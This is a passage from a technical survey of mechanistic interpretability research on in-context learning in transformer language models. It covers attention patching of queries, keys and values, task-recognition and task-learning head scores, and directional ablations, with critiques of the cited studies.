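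The choice of $p$ determines what the intervention isolates. To remove only the head's preference between labels, we keep the total weight on the labels fixed and divide it evenly between them. A uniform pattern over the whole prompt would also change how much attention the labels receive in total. Keeping the total fixed requires averaging the labels' weights after the softmax, since averaging their scores before it can change the total. In the example, the weights are in the ratio 3 : 1 : 1. Averaging the two labels' scores gives each label 0.39 and the first token 0.22, so the labels' total weight falls from 0.80 to 0.78. Averaging their weights instead gives each label exactly 0.4.

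The reverse intervention keeps the attention weights and replaces the values. If the new values come from a prompt with the labels swapped, the head attends to the same positions but copies the other label from each. This tests whether the label's identity reaches the output through the head's values.

When an experimental change alters both weights and values, *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) splits the change in the head's output into two terms. With primes for the altered run,

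$$\Delta a_i=\sum_j\alpha'_{ij}\,W_OW_V(x'_j-x_j)+\sum_j(\alpha'_{ij}-\alpha_{ij})\,W_OW_V\,x_j$$

The first sum is the effect of the changed values, and the second is the effect of the changed attention. The equation is exact, but other exact splits are possible because the two changes can interact. This version includes the interaction in the effect of the values.

Running separate patches has the same difficulty. In *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (2026), patching one head's attention pattern alone scored 0.35 on a measure of how well the patch recovered the original effect, and patching what the head wrote scored 0.88. According to the paper, the two scores are not an additive decomposition. They still show that this head's effect depended more on what it wrote than on where it attended.

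### Patching one connection

The most precise interventions replace the query, the keys or the values that one head uses for particular tokens. Take the connection from a "positive" label to the final colon, and a second prompt, the donor, that supplies the replacement vectors:

1. Run the donor prompt and record the query at the colon and the key and value at the label.
2. Run the original prompt up to the chosen head.
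3. To test the query, replace the colon's query, recompute all of its attention scores and keep the original values.
4. To test the key, keep the colon's query, recompute only its score for this label with the donor's key, and keep the original values.
5. To test the value, keep all the attention weights and replace only the vector copied from the label.

Even the key patch affects other positions, because the softmax makes the weights sum to one. Suppose the donor's key gives "positive" the same score as "negative". The weights then become one third each, and the head adds 0.33 to both labels. The weight on "negative" rises from 0.2 to 0.33 although its own key did not change.

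Two features of current models complicate the code. Many models encode position by rotating queries and keys, so a recorded key can carry the donor's position. Prompts that line up token for token avoid this. Several heads may also share one set of keys and values. Qwen3-4B-Base has 32 heads but only eight such sets in each layer, so overwriting a stored key changes the input to four heads. *How VLMs Plan What's Next* (2026), which patches heads in a vision-language model, recomputes the scores of the chosen head alone, so the other three keep the original keys.

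### Country and capital in Gemma-2

In *Contextualize-then-Aggregate*, Bakalova, Veitsman and colleagues (2025) used patches of this kind to follow task information from the demonstrations to the answer in Google's Gemma-2 2B. Their five tasks were capitalising a word, naming a country's capital, turning a present-tense verb into the past tense, naming an athlete's sport, and copying a word. They patched all heads in all layers at once, so the results concern connections between prompt positions rather than individual heads.

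The experiments cut a connection by replacing the keys and values that the receiving token reads, rather than by masking the connection. The replacements came from a prompt of random words in the same format, so the receiving token could still attend there, but what it read contained no information about the task. The first reduced network kept only the connections from each demonstration's input to its output, from the query item to the final separator (the token at which the model answers), and from the demonstration outputs to that separator. It kept at least 85% of the full model's accuracy on three tasks but less than 60% on capitals and capitalisation. Adding connections between demonstrations recovered most of the loss. With ten demonstrations of capitals, the full model scored 88%, the reduced network 41%, and the network with added connections 80%.

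They then asked whether the final separator attends to demonstrations that resemble the query item, as it would if these connections worked like an induction circuit. In the reduced networks they had chosen, they took the connections from demonstration outputs to the final separator and replaced either the keys or the queries with those from other valid prompts for the same task. The table shows percent accuracy with ten demonstrations.

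| Task | Unpatched | Keys replaced | Queries replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| present to past tense | 94 | 94 | 96 |
| country to capital | 80 | 81 | 81 |
| copying | 96 | 98 | 96 |
| capitalisation | 97 | 99 | 98 |
| athlete to sport | 87 | 91 | 87 |

With three demonstrations, the largest fall was 3 points. Each test set had only 100 prompts, so a difference of this size is a few answers. Bakalova and colleagues conclude that these connections carry task information only through the values, not through how the model divides its attention.

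The evidence for the values' role comes partly from another patch. Performance survived when the keys and values were both replaced with ones from different examples of the same task. It collapsed on four of the five tasks when the replacements came from mismatched pairs, such as "France" with "London". The connections therefore carry the relation between input and output, and the values most likely carry it, since exchanging the keys alone had almost no effect.

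This conclusion is slightly stronger than the experiment supports. The donor keys came from valid prompts for the same task, so a key that marked a token as "the output of a country-capital pair" would have survived the exchange. The test shows that the model doesn't need the keys of these particular demonstrations. Stable accuracy also doesn't prove that the attention weights stayed the same. If every demonstration's value carries the same task information, the model can shift its attention among them without changing its answer. Bakalova and colleagues acknowledge that the separator before each output might still guide attention in a way that resembles an induction head.

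Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *How Few-Shot Examples Add Up*, found conditions under which keys do matter in the same model. They mixed clear demonstrations with ambiguous ones, such as "put" to "put", which fits both copying and the past tense. Function vector heads mostly attended more to recent demonstrations on ordinary prompts, but on the mixed prompts they attended more to the clear ones. Giving the ambiguous demonstrations keys from clear ones removed this bias, and giving the clear demonstrations keys from ambiguous ones had a similar effect.

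They also ran the model with and without attention between demonstrations, then built function vectors from all four combinations of queries and keys from one run with values from the same or the other run. They scored each vector by the model's accuracy when the vector was added to a prompt with no demonstrations. The most consistent gains came from queries and keys, particularly on ambiguous prompts, while the effect of the values varied more. So attention in Gemma-2 2B can depend on the content of the demonstrations when some are more useful than others. Here attention selects informative demonstrations, but this isn't evidence that it selects the one most similar to the query item.

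### A key and a value at each label in Qwen3

In classification with invented labels, the model has to find the label that goes with sentences like the query, so the demonstrations are not interchangeable. Gao and Gao studied this case in Qwen3-4B-Base, with labels such as "foo" and "bar". They argue that each label token works like an entry in a small memory, with the class of the preceding sentence as its key and the label's identity as its value.

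To find the value, they swapped "foo" and "bar" throughout the prompt, which reverses the correct answer, and patched activations from the swapped prompt into the original run. Patching the values in the eight heads that most sharply distinguish matching labels from the others lowered the original answer's lead by 2.16 nats. Patching the keys in the same heads raised it by 0.56 nats. Across all heads in layers 21 to 29, the values at the label tokens accounted for 86% of the swap's effect.

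The replacement must be restricted to certain layers to reveal anything about the model. Replacing both keys and values at the label tokens in every layer reproduced the whole effect, 7.18 nats, but Gao and Gao point out that this must happen in any transformer, even an untrained one. The two prompts differ only at the label tokens, so if every other token reads the keys and values of the exchanged prompt in every layer, it computes exactly what it would have computed in that prompt. The result therefore only checks that the code works.

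To find out what the keys depend on, they kept the labels the same and replaced one demonstration's sentence with one from the other class. In the eight heads, the altered keys lowered the lead by 0.55 nats, while the altered values raised it by 0.10. Replacing the sentence with another of the same class and length changed the lead by only 0.08 nats, so the effect came from the sentence's class, not its wording.

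These eight-head comparisons are the clearest evidence for the separation. In their text, Gao and Gao attribute the larger figure for layers 21 to 29 (2.35 of 2.87 nats) to the keys alone, but their results table lists it under keys and values together. The evidence from their other two models, SmolLM3-3B and Llama-3.2-3B, is also less specific. In Llama, for example, they traced the changed sentence to the middle layers by moving keys and values together, and the whole effect was only 0.23 nats.

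The writers are about twenty heads in layers 10 to 23 that copy each sentence's class into its label token. No single writer accounts for more than 5% of the effect, and removing six of them had no larger effect than removing six random heads from the same layers. At the final arrow, where the model answers, about ninety reader heads in the upper layers then attend to labels whose key matches the query's class and copy those labels. Removing twenty readers lowered the correct label's lead by 0.74 nats, while removing twenty random heads raised it by 0.02. The most important single reader accounted for 0.09 nats.

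The class of the query sentence reaches the readers through their queries. Changing the query to one of the other class moved the answer by 1.33 nats. Two heads in layers 22 and 23 carried 0.53 of this, and most of their effect disappeared when Gao and Gao held the attention queries of layers 24 to 29 at their original values. The model thus uses queries for the new sentence's class, keys for the classes of the old ones, and values for the labels. (About two dozen further heads write against the most recent label, somewhat like the cancellers that Wang found among function vector heads.)

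### How much attention the labels get in total

The readers must also divide their attention between the labels and the rest of the prompt. Gao and Gao describe the share that goes to matching labels as

$$m=\frac{n\,e^{L}}{n\,e^{L}+(N-n)+r}$$

Here $N$ is the number of labels in the prompt, $n$ the number that match the query's class, $L$ the score advantage of a match, and $r$ the combined weight of the sink and all other tokens. The constants fitted on prompts with twelve demonstrations predicted the share to within 0.1 for 127 of 140 heads. They also worked fairly well with one label per class, but overestimated the share with eighteen demonstrations, where adding labels mostly spread a fixed amount of attention across more labels.

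The invented head fits this equation with $N=2$, $n=1$, $e^L=3$ and $r=1$. If $r$ rises to 9, the head's weights on the two labels fall to 0.23 and 0.08. Their ratio is still 3 to 1, but total support drops from 0.8 to 0.31 and the lead drops from 0.4 to 0.15.

Qwen3-4B-Base has a signal that mainly acts on $r$. The signal is a direction in the residual stream at the final arrow that lowers the readers' score for the sink when some label in the prompt repeats. Adding this direction to prompts with four different labels lowered the sink's score relative to matching labels by 1.75 to 3.65 nats in three strong readers, but widened the gap between matching and other labels by less than 0.5 nats. Without the signal, the readers attend mostly to the sink. When no label repeated, the intact model answered with a label on 10% of prompts, compared with 67% for Llama-3.2-3B.

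This is quite close to a mechanism for task recognition in the narrower sense, because it affects whether the model answers with any of the labels. But it isn't purely that, because when a reader already favors the matching label, putting more attention on labels also increases that label's lead, as in the example with invented numbers.

### Task, model or method

The two studies seem to disagree about whether attention depends on the query, probably mainly because their tasks differ. When Gemma-2 names the capital of a new country, the answer isn't among the demonstrated outputs, so copying the capital of the most similar country would be wrong. Every demonstration illustrates the same relation, so the model can use any of them. In Gao and Gao's prompts, the answer is one of the demonstrated labels, but half of the demonstrations have a label that is wrong for the query, so a model that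 couldn't match the query with a class would have to guess. Bakalova and colleagues accept that a circuit in which attention follows similarity is a reasonable account of text classification.

Differences between the models are a weaker explanation. When the demonstrations differed in usefulness, Wang and colleagues changed Gemma-2's attention by exchanging keys, so the model has heads whose attention depends on the demonstrations' content. But Bakalova and colleagues ran the key and query exchanges only on the 2-billion-parameter version, and Gemma-2 and Qwen3 might still handle the same task differently.

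The methods also differ in ways that could hide small effects. Gao and Gao measured the lead of the correct label, which can fall by half a nat without changing any answer. Bakalova and colleagues measured accuracy, which was above 90% on three of their five tasks. Their donor prompts also kept the task the same, while Gao and Gao deliberately changed a demonstration's class. Even so, if Gemma-2 had needed to match the query item with a particular demonstration, replacing every query vector with one from another prompt should have caused many errors. A direct test would run both tasks on both models with the same patches and measure. If keys mattered for invented labels but not for capitals in both models, the task would explain the difference in results.

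In the invented head, values handle task recognition and attention handles task learning. The readers in Qwen3 partly fit this description, because their values supply the labels and their attention favours the right one. Gemma-2 does not fit it. When Bakalova and colleagues patched in mismatched pairs of countries and capitals, many of the wrong answers were still capitals. The patched connections had kept information about the set of possible answers but lost the relation that picks out the right one. Both kinds of information probably travel through the values. On the athlete task, mismatched pairs preserved more than 90% of the accuracy, so information about the kinds of input and output was nearly enough. The model could supply the right sport from what it learned in training, much as the models Min and colleagues tested could often classify correctly with random labels.

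## Finding and removing task recognition heads and task learning heads

The methods so far divide a head's effect by the route it takes through the network, or by whether it comes from attention or from the copied vectors. Yang and colleagues use "component" in the other sense, to mean a part of in-context learning. They look for heads whose outputs support task recognition or task learning, as they narrowly define these terms, and then remove each group. If the two abilities depend on different heads, removing the task recognition heads should make the model answer with words outside the label set, while removing the task learning heads should leave it guessing among the labels.

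### Scoring a head's output against the labels

Task Subspace Logit Attribution compares each head's output with the unembedding vectors of the task's labels. These vectors span the task subspace, which contains all their linear combinations. With two labels, the subspace is a plane, which takes up only two of the 4,096 dimensions in Llama-3-8B's residual stream. Any part of a head's output that is perpendicular to this plane has no direct effect on either label's logit.

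The procedure has four steps:

1. Build prompts with eight demonstrations for the first 50 queries of a dataset, run the model, and record every head's output $a$ at the last token.
2. Put the label vectors side by side as the columns of a matrix $U$, and compute the matrix $\Pi$ that projects any vector onto the task subspace.
3. Compute a TR score and a TL score for every head on every prompt.
4. Add up each head's scores over the 50 prompts, rank the heads once by each score, and take the top 3% of each ranking (about 30 heads in Llama-3-8B).

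The TR score is the length of the part of the output that lies in the task subspace:

$$\text{TR}(a)=\lVert \Pi a\rVert,\qquad \Pi=U(U^\top U)^{-1}U^\top$$

The TL score is the average margin that the output creates between the correct label $y^*$ and the incorrect ones, divided by the TR score:

$$\text{TL}(a)=\frac{1}{\text{TR}(a)}\cdot\frac{1}{|\mathbb{Y}|-1}\sum_{y'\neq y^*}(u_{y^*}-u_{y'})\cdot a$$

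Dividing by the TR score removes the size of the output and leaves only its direction. If $\delta$ is the vector from the average incorrect label to the correct one, and $\theta$ is the angle between $\delta$ and the projected output, the TL score equals $\lVert\delta\rVert\cos\theta$. A high TL score therefore means that the head's output within the task subspace points towards the correct label and away from the others, even if that output is small. Yang and colleagues describe task recognition heads as pulling the residual stream towards the task subspace, and task learning heads as rotating it within that subspace.

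### Two heads in three dimensions

Suppose the residual stream had only three dimensions. The correct label's vector is (1, 0, 0), the other label's is (0, 1, 0), and the third dimension affects neither logit. Two heads write the following outputs:

| Head | Output | Sum of label logits | Margin | TR score | TL score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | (2, 1.8, 0.2) | 3.8 | 0.2 | 2.69 | 0.07 |
| Q | (0.5, −0.4, 1) | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.64 | 1.41 |

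P's projection onto the plane of the labels is (2, 1.8), whose length is $\sqrt{2^2+1.8^2}=2.69$. Its margin is $2-1.8=0.2$, so its TL score is $0.2/2.69=0.07$. Q's projection has a length of 0.64 and a margin of 0.9, so its TL score is 1.41. This is almost the highest score possible, because the two label vectors are $\sqrt2\approx1.414$ apart. P scores low because it strongly increases both labels by similar amounts. Q writes much less to the labels, but nearly all of it favours the correct one.

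If we looked for task learning heads only by direct logit attribution to the correct label, P would come first, with 2 against Q's 0.5. Lieberum and colleagues ranked heads this way in 2023, on questions with the four answers A, B, C and D, and separately ranked them by how much they raised the sum of all four letters' logits. Yang and colleagues object that the first ranking ignores competition between the labels, as P shows, and that the second depends too much on the chosen words. A head that raises the logits of "positive" and "negative" may not raise those of "favourable" and "unfavourable".

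### The theorem behind the TR score

Yang and colleagues support the TR score with a theorem about random subspaces. In a space with thousands of dimensions, a random subspace with as many dimensions as there are labels captures only a tiny part of a head's fixed output. If the task subspace captures much more than that, it probably captures more than any of a large number of random subspaces, and the theorem gives a lower bound on this probability.

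With two labels, the calculation is simple. Let $x$ be the share of the output's squared length that lies in the plane of the labels, and $d$ the number of dimensions. The probability that a random plane captures at least as much is

$$(1-x)^{(d-2)/2}$$

In Llama-3-8B, a random plane captures about 0.05% of the squared length on average. If the task subspace captures 1%, the chance that one random plane captures at least as much is about one in 860 million, so the task subspace captures more than all of a million random planes with a probability of more than 99.8%. But a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens has about 8 billion pairs, and with that many planes the lower bound on this probability for the same head falls below zero and gives no guarantee.

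The theorem also concerns the share of a head's output that lies in the task subspace, whereas the ranking uses the absolute length of that part. A head with an output of length 100 and a projection of length 3 onto the plane would outrank P. That projection accounts for only 0.09% of the output's squared length, and about 16% of random planes in Llama-3-8B's residual stream would capture at least as much. Dividing the TR score by the length of the whole output would make the ranking consistent with the theorem.

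The random-subspace assumption is doubtful too. Yang and colleagues argue that the task subspace covers related words because their unembedding vectors lie close together. If so, the planes for different word pairs are not independent random planes. The theorem makes it unlikely that a high share arises by chance, but it doesn't show that a head recognises the task.

### Removing the two groups

Yang and colleagues tested six models with 3 to 34 billion parameters, three from the Llama 3 family, two from Qwen and one from Yi. The seven datasets cover film-review sentiment, subjectivity, question types, and whether one statement follows from another. They used prompts with eight demonstrations and up to 1,000 queries per test set. After removing the top 3% of heads by one score or the other, they measured accuracy and the TR ratio, the share of answers inside the label set.

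In Llama-3-8B, removing the task recognition heads cut the TR ratio from nearly 100% to about 20%, averaged over the datasets. Accuracy, which can't exceed the TR ratio, also fell drastically. Removing the task learning heads lowered accuracy by about 30% but the TR ratio by only about 10%. The paper reports the same pattern in the other five models.

These results are close to the prediction for task learning heads. A model that stays in the label set 90% of the time and guesses within it would score about 36% on these datasets. The small drop in the TR ratio doesn't imply that the task learning heads also recognise labels. A head that raises the correct label and lowers the incorrect one helps the correct label beat words such as "the", so removing it can push an answer out of the label set even if the head gave the labels no support as a group.

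The two main measures show that the model can lose much of its task learning and keep most of its task recognition, but they can't show the reverse. Once removing task recognition heads pushes 80% of the answers outside the label set, accuracy is low whether or not the model can still tell the labels apart. To find out whether the removal also damages task learning, we would have to compare the scores of the allowed labels on every prompt, or measure accuracy among the answers that stay in the set.

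Each of these ablations removes whole heads, although Yang and colleagues call them fine-grained. Removing head P would remove its contribution to both labels, including the slightly larger contribution to the correct one, and anything it sends to later layers. Yang and colleagues separate task recognition from task learning by how they select the heads and by measuring the TR ratio as well as accuracy.

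### Random heads, thresholds and other datasets

As a control, Yang and colleagues removed 3% of heads, chosen at random from outside the two selected groups. This is a reasonable check that removing any 30 heads wouldn't do the same damage. But the task recognition heads are deeper than the task learning heads in all six models. In Llama-3-8B, which has 32 layers, the top task recognition heads are in layer 26 on average and the top task learning heads in layer 17. Heads drawn from the whole network will mostly come from earlier layers than the task recognition heads. A control drawn from the same layers, like Huang's, would avoid this mismatch.

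A second experiment by Yang and colleagues does match the groups of heads by layer. They removed three heads from every layer: those with the highest TR scores, those with the highest TL scores, or three chosen at random. Removing the top TR heads stopped the residual stream from moving gradually towards the task subspace, and removing the top TL heads collapsed the gap between the correct and incorrect labels. Removing random heads had a negligible effect. This experiment measured positions in the residual stream rather than answers, and these measurements are even closer to the quantities used to select the heads.

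The results depend little on the 3% threshold. Yang and colleagues varied it from 1% to 10% in one-point steps. At every setting, removing task learning heads lowered accuracy and left the TR ratio largely unchanged, while removing task recognition heads lowered both. They take this to mean that many heads contribute to each ability to different degrees, rather than a few heads accounting for most of it.

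Using some of the same queries for both selection and testing may slightly favour the method. Yang and colleagues scored heads on the first 50 queries and tested the ablations on the first 1,000 test examples, so up to 5% of a full test set, and more of a smaller one, was also used to choose the heads. Separate examples would be cleaner, but with a drop as large as 80 points in the TR ratio, 50 shared prompts are unlikely to change the conclusion.

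As a better test of generality, Yang and colleagues removed the task recognition heads they had found on SST-2, a film-review dataset, and measured performance on the other six datasets. In the three Llama models, accuracy and the TR ratio fell to near zero on a second set of film reviews and on two datasets about whether one statement follows from another, which use the labels "true" and "false" (one also has "maybe"). The drops were smaller on SNLI, a third dataset of this kind, and on a dataset of question types. Yi-34B's performance fell a lot on SNLI but not on the second set of reviews, and the effects were smaller overall in the Qwen models. So the same heads often matter for different label sets, though how much depends on the model and the task.

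### Comparison with direct logit attribution

Yang and colleagues also selected heads by direct logit attribution and repeated the ablation on Llama-3-8B. Removing the heads with the highest summed label logits lowered the TR ratio, as expected. But removing the heads that most raised the correct label's logit did not reduce the model to guessing among the labels. The two lists of heads were very similar, and both overlapped strongly with the heads that have high TR scores. Most of the supposed task learning heads therefore raised the logits of the other labels along with that of the correct one, like P in the example.

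This is good evidence against using the correct label's logit alone, but that is the weakest version of direct logit attribution. The usual version for comparing two answers takes the margin between them, and the numerator of the TL score is this margin averaged over the incorrect labels. The plain margin and the TL score would both rank Q above P, but they differ on a head that writes (6, 4, 0), which has a margin of 2, more than twice Q's, but a TL score of only 0.28. The plain margin is probably better for predicting how much the model loses when we remove a head. The TL score is more useful for finding heads that do little in the task subspace except separate the labels. Removing the heads with the largest plain margins would show whether dividing by the TR score improves the separation at all.

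The TR score is also closer to direct logit attribution than its geometric definition suggests. If $\ell=U^\top a$ is the list of logits that a head adds to the labels, then

$$\text{TR}(a)^2=\ell^\top(U^\top U)^{-1}\ell$$

When the label vectors are at right angles and have length one, this is the sum of the squared logits. We can calculate the TR score from the label logits and label vectors alone, so it adds no information about how a head affects related words. It combines the same logits differently from the plain sum. A head that adds 2 to one label's logit and subtracts 2 from the other's has a sum of 0 but a TR score of 2.83.

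Yang and colleagues tested whether the TR score depends less on the exact labels than summed logits do. They used each method to choose task recognition heads on SST-2 with the labels "positive" and "negative", then relabelled the demonstrations "favourable" and "unfavourable" and removed the same heads. In every model except Qwen2.5-32B, five of the six tested, removing the heads chosen by the TR score reduced accuracy and the TR ratio significantly more than removing those chosen by summed logits. The difference was greatest in the Llama models. This test removed the top 10% of heads, or about 100 in Llama-3-8B, so it doesn't show how well the usual 3% would transfer.

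The result supports the TR score but not necessarily the explanation that the plane of "positive" and "negative" contains the new labels. The score also selects heads that write a contrast between good and bad, which the plain sum misses because the contributions cancel. That contrast could easily carry over to "favourable" and "unfavourable". Removing it would lower accuracy, and would also lower the TR ratio if the correct label no longer had the highest logit in the vocabulary. Separating heads that raise the logits of both labels from heads that write the contrast would distinguish these explanations.

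### Heads that the scores can misplace

The TR score is a length, so it doesn't distinguish a head that raises the label logits from one that lowers them. If we reverse P's effect on the labels, its output becomes (−2, −1.8, 0.2). The TR score is still 2.69, although removing this head would make the model more likely to answer with a label. The sum of the label logits is −3.8, and its negative sign shows that the head suppresses the labels.

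In *Copy Suppression*, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023) studied one such head, in layer 10 of GPT-2 small. When earlier layers predict a word that has already appeared in the text, this head attends to the earlier occurrence and lowers the word's logit. After "All's fair in love and", for example, it lowers the logit of "love", which makes "war" more likely. For 85% of the tokens in the vocabulary, when the head attended to a token, that token's logit was among the ten it reduced most. A classification prompt seems very likely to trigger this behaviour, because the model is about to repeat a label that appears several times in the demonstrations. A head that subtracted 2 from the correct label's logit and left the other label's logit unchanged would have a TR score of 2 and a TL score of −1.

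Removing the whole group in Llama-3-8B sharply reduced the TR ratio, so the heads that support labels must outweigh any that suppress them. The group could still include some suppressing heads, and removing them would offset part of the damage. Wang avoids this by giving each head a signed role. The screening subtracts the average attribution under shuffled demonstration labels, leaving only the part that depends on the demonstrated pairing. Paired interventions then show whether a head supports or opposes the answer when the demonstrated rule changes, and the ablations on new prompts keep those roles fixed. For task recognition, we could similarly rank heads by the average logit they add to the labels minus the average they add to the whole vocabulary.

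The TR score also doesn't compare the labels with other words, although Yang and colleagues define task recognition as widening the gap between the two. Subtracting the vocabulary average would fix this. Suppose "the" has the unembedding vector (0.7, 0.7, 0). A head that writes (2, 2, 0) adds 2 to each label but 2.8 to "the". This head has a higher TR score than P, but it makes the labels less likely relative to "the".

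The TR score favors heads with large outputs, while the TL score has the opposite weakness and can rank a head highly even if it barely affects the labels. A head that writes (0.01, −0.01, 3) adds almost nothing to the labels, but that small contribution points in exactly the right direction, so its TL score is 1.41, the maximum. Adding up scores over 50 prompts helps, because the scores of a head whose negligible output points in random directions will average out near zero. But a head whose negligible output consistently points in the right direction will stay near the top. Requiring a minimum TR score or a minimum margin would exclude it.

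Removing such a head might still lower accuracy, because later layers could read the 3 in the third dimension and use it to choose a label. The task learning heads in Llama-3-8B are about halfway through the network on average, so many later layers could do this. The 30% drop in accuracy therefore doesn't prove that these heads work by rotating the residual stream within the task subspace. Freezing later heads and MLPs at their recorded outputs would show how much of the drop comes from the heads' direct effect on the labels.

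With three or more labels, as in three of the seven datasets, averaging over the incorrect labels can also make the TL score misleading. If a head adds 3 to the correct label and 4 and 0 to the others, its average margin is $3-2=1$ and its TL score is positive, even though it pushes the model towards the incorrect label that gained 4. Comparing the correct label with the highest-scoring incorrect label would match the model's choice more closely.

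The difference in depth between the two groups may also be partly a product of the scores. To explain the difference, Yang and colleagues projected the residual stream after each layer onto the label vectors. The correct label overtook the incorrect ones after only a few layers, while the labels overtook other words much later, which agrees with task learning heads coming first. However, the TR score rises with the size of a head's output, so heads in later layers will rank higher if they write longer vectors, even if those vectors are no more closely aligned with the labels.

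Yang and colleagues gave Llama-3-8B prompts that combined two tasks, naming a country's capital and then giving the opposite of an adjective. The heads' TR scores on the two tasks had a rank correlation of 0.84, compared with 0.30 for their TL scores. Removing task recognition heads found for one task also harmed the other, whereas removing task learning heads had little effect on the other task. They conclude that one set of heads tracks both sets of possible answers. Heads with large outputs in every direction would also produce a high correlation. But output size can't be the whole explanation, because the outputs of the top task recognition heads align much more closely with the task subspace than those of random heads. The top task recognition heads also attend more to the demonstration labels than task learning heads or random heads do, and the TR score doesn't measure attention.

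### Removing one direction from a head

Instead of sorting heads into groups, we can remove only part of what a head writes. Let $\delta$ be the difference between the two label vectors. To delete a head's preference between the labels, we subtract its component along this direction:

$$a'=a-\frac{\delta\cdot a}{\delta\cdot\delta}\,\delta$$

For P, $\delta$ is (1, −1, 0), $\delta\cdot a$ is 0.2 and $\delta\cdot\delta$ is 2, so we subtract $0.1\times(1,-1,0)$ and get (1.9, 1.9, 0.2). The table compares this with other ways to cut P's output.

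| What we remove from P | What remains | Sum of label logits | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| nothing | (2, 1.8, 0.2) | 3.8 | 0.2 |
| the margin component | (1.9, 1.9, 0.2) | 3.8 | 0 |
| the component shared by both labels | (0.1, −0.1, 0.2) | 0 | 0.2 |
| everything in the task subspace | (0, 0, 0.2) | 0 | 0 |
| the whole head | (0, 0, 0) | 0 | 0 |

Removing the margin component takes away P's direct contribution to task learning but keeps the one to task recognition. Removing the shared component does the reverse. The last two rows have the same direct effect on the labels but leave different inputs for later layers, so comparing them shows whether anything outside the task subspace matters.

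Real label vectors usually have different lengths, so removing the margin between labels can also change the total. If the vectors are (2, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0), a head that writes (1, 1, 0) adds 2 and 1 to the labels. Subtracting its component along the difference leaves (0.6, 1.2, 0), which adds 1.2 to each. This removes the margin but lowers the total from 3 to 2.4. To preserve the total, we solve for the output that adds 1.5 to each label, which is (0.75, 1.5, 0). With more than two labels, we remove the differences between all of them. If we removed only the difference between the correct label and the average of the rest, the head could still add more to one incorrect label than to another.

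McDougall and colleagues provide the closest precedent. Their experiment kept the proposed function of the suppression head and removed everything else. For every token that the head attended to, they projected the copied vector onto that token's own unembedding vector and kept the result only if it was negative. They measured how far the model's predictions moved from the intact ones, and compared this with the shift when they replaced the head's direct effect with its average:

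$$\text{effect explained}=1-\frac{D_{\text{partial}}}{D_{\text{mean}}}$$

Here $D$ is the KL divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions. Keeping only the negative projections preserved 81.1% of the head's effect on ordinary web text. The figure fell only to 76.9% when the experiment also averaged out what the head copied from all but the 5% of earlier tokens that the model considered most likely to come next. So a narrow set of directions can account for most of a head's effect, at least in one head that mainly affects the output directly.

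Ahmad, Joshi and Modi (2025), in *Beyond Components*, searched for the directions instead of specifying them in advance. They used singular value decomposition to split the matrices of every head and MLP in GPT-2 small into ranked sets of independent directions. They then learned a weight between 0 and 1 for each direction, where 1 kept the value from the original prompt and 0 replaced it with the value from an altered prompt. On a task of working out which of two people receives something, a model that kept about 9% of the directions gave the intact model's answer 77% of the time. It was 70% accurate, compared with 79% for the intact model.

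Ahmad, Joshi and Modi also found several functions in a single head. In a head that copies the right name to the output, one direction separated names from actions, another marked people and a third marked the first token of the text. They based these descriptions largely on which tokens activate each direction, and they acknowledge that they haven't settled what each one causes. Their clearest causal result comes from a pronoun task, where changing the strength of the directions for "he" and "she" flipped the model's prediction.

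A simpler ablation removes one of the numbers inside a head before the output matrix $W_O$. *Where Do LLMs Retrieve Network Information?* (2026) does this at every token, which removes one term of the head's output and leaves the others intact. But $W_O$ fixes the direction each number adds to the output, and that direction may not align with the difference between two labels. *Necessary, Decodable and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable* (2026) zeroes whole heads but then decomposes their recorded outputs to look for several kinds of information in one head. It flags directions that change when only the prompt's surface wording changes, which would be a sensible check for label directions too.

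Neither the copy suppression experiment nor the one with learned weights used prompts with demonstrations. To apply the idea here, we could remove only the margin component from all 30 task learning heads and, separately, only the part outside the task subspace. If the first removal lowered accuracy by about as much as removing the whole heads, that would support Yang and colleagues' account. If the second removal did, these heads would mainly be supplying information for later layers.

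The cut also removes the margin component from the input to later layers, so this experiment would still combine direct and downstream effects unless we held those layers fixed. A middle layer may also represent "positive" in a direction very different from the unembedding vector for "positive". Removing the margin component would then miss most of the head's preference, and a small effect would show only that we had removed the wrong direction.

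### Whether the selection guarantees the result

The TR score selects heads that contribute a lot to the label logits, and the TR ratio measures whether a label has the highest logit. Removing P subtracts 2 from one label's logit and 1.8 from the other's, so unless later layers compensate, both must fall relative to any word whose logit P didn't raise. A fall in the TR ratio is therefore partly built into the selection. It would happen whether the head identified the possible answers itself or only passed on the result of earlier computation.

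The objection is weaker for task learning heads. Because the TL score ignores the size of the head's output, a high score doesn't guarantee that removing the head will make the correct label less likely. The drop in accuracy is therefore more informative than the collapse of the TR ratio, although it's harder to explain how removing these heads causes it.

Gema, Alex and Minervini (2026), in *Logit-Contribution Scoring Identifies Non-Literal Retrieval Heads*, faced the same objection with retrieval heads, which fetch information from a long text. Their prompts contain one relevant sentence among thousands of tokens, and the answer depends on its meaning. They score a head by how much it adds to the answer's logit from the relevant sentence, minus what it adds from an average stretch of other text of the same length:

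$$S=\sum_{j\in R}\phi_j-\frac{n}{N-n}\sum_{j\notin R}\phi_j$$

Here $\phi_j$ is the amount the head adds to the answer's logit by copying from token $j$, $R$ is the relevant sentence, $n$ is the length of $R$, and $N$ is the length of the whole text. In Qwen3-8B, ablating the 50 heads with the highest scores reduced the overlap between the model's answers and the correct ones from 0.401 to zero on 800 new prompts. Ablating random heads left the overlap between 0.358 and 0.402.

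As a control, Gema and colleagues ablated the heads with the most negative scores, which they describe as adding just as much to the answer's logit, but mostly from text outside the relevant sentence. Performance stayed close to the original level, as it did with random heads. If losing contributions to the answer's logit were enough to explain the earlier damage, performance should have dropped here too. They conclude that the first result is not merely a consequence of removing output aligned with the answer.

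The control is a good idea, but the score doesn't guarantee that the two groups of heads match. A head can get a very negative score by adding to the answer's logit from other text or by lowering it from the relevant sentence. Only the first kind is a suitable control, since ablating the second should help the model. The ablation also replaced only a head's query vector with an average one, which changes where the head attends but doesn't delete its output. A head that adds to the answer's logit wherever it attends may keep most of its contribution. If the control heads had lost an equal amount of support for the answer, relative to other words, performance would be expected to drop somewhat. It didn't, which suggests that the two groups were not fully matched.

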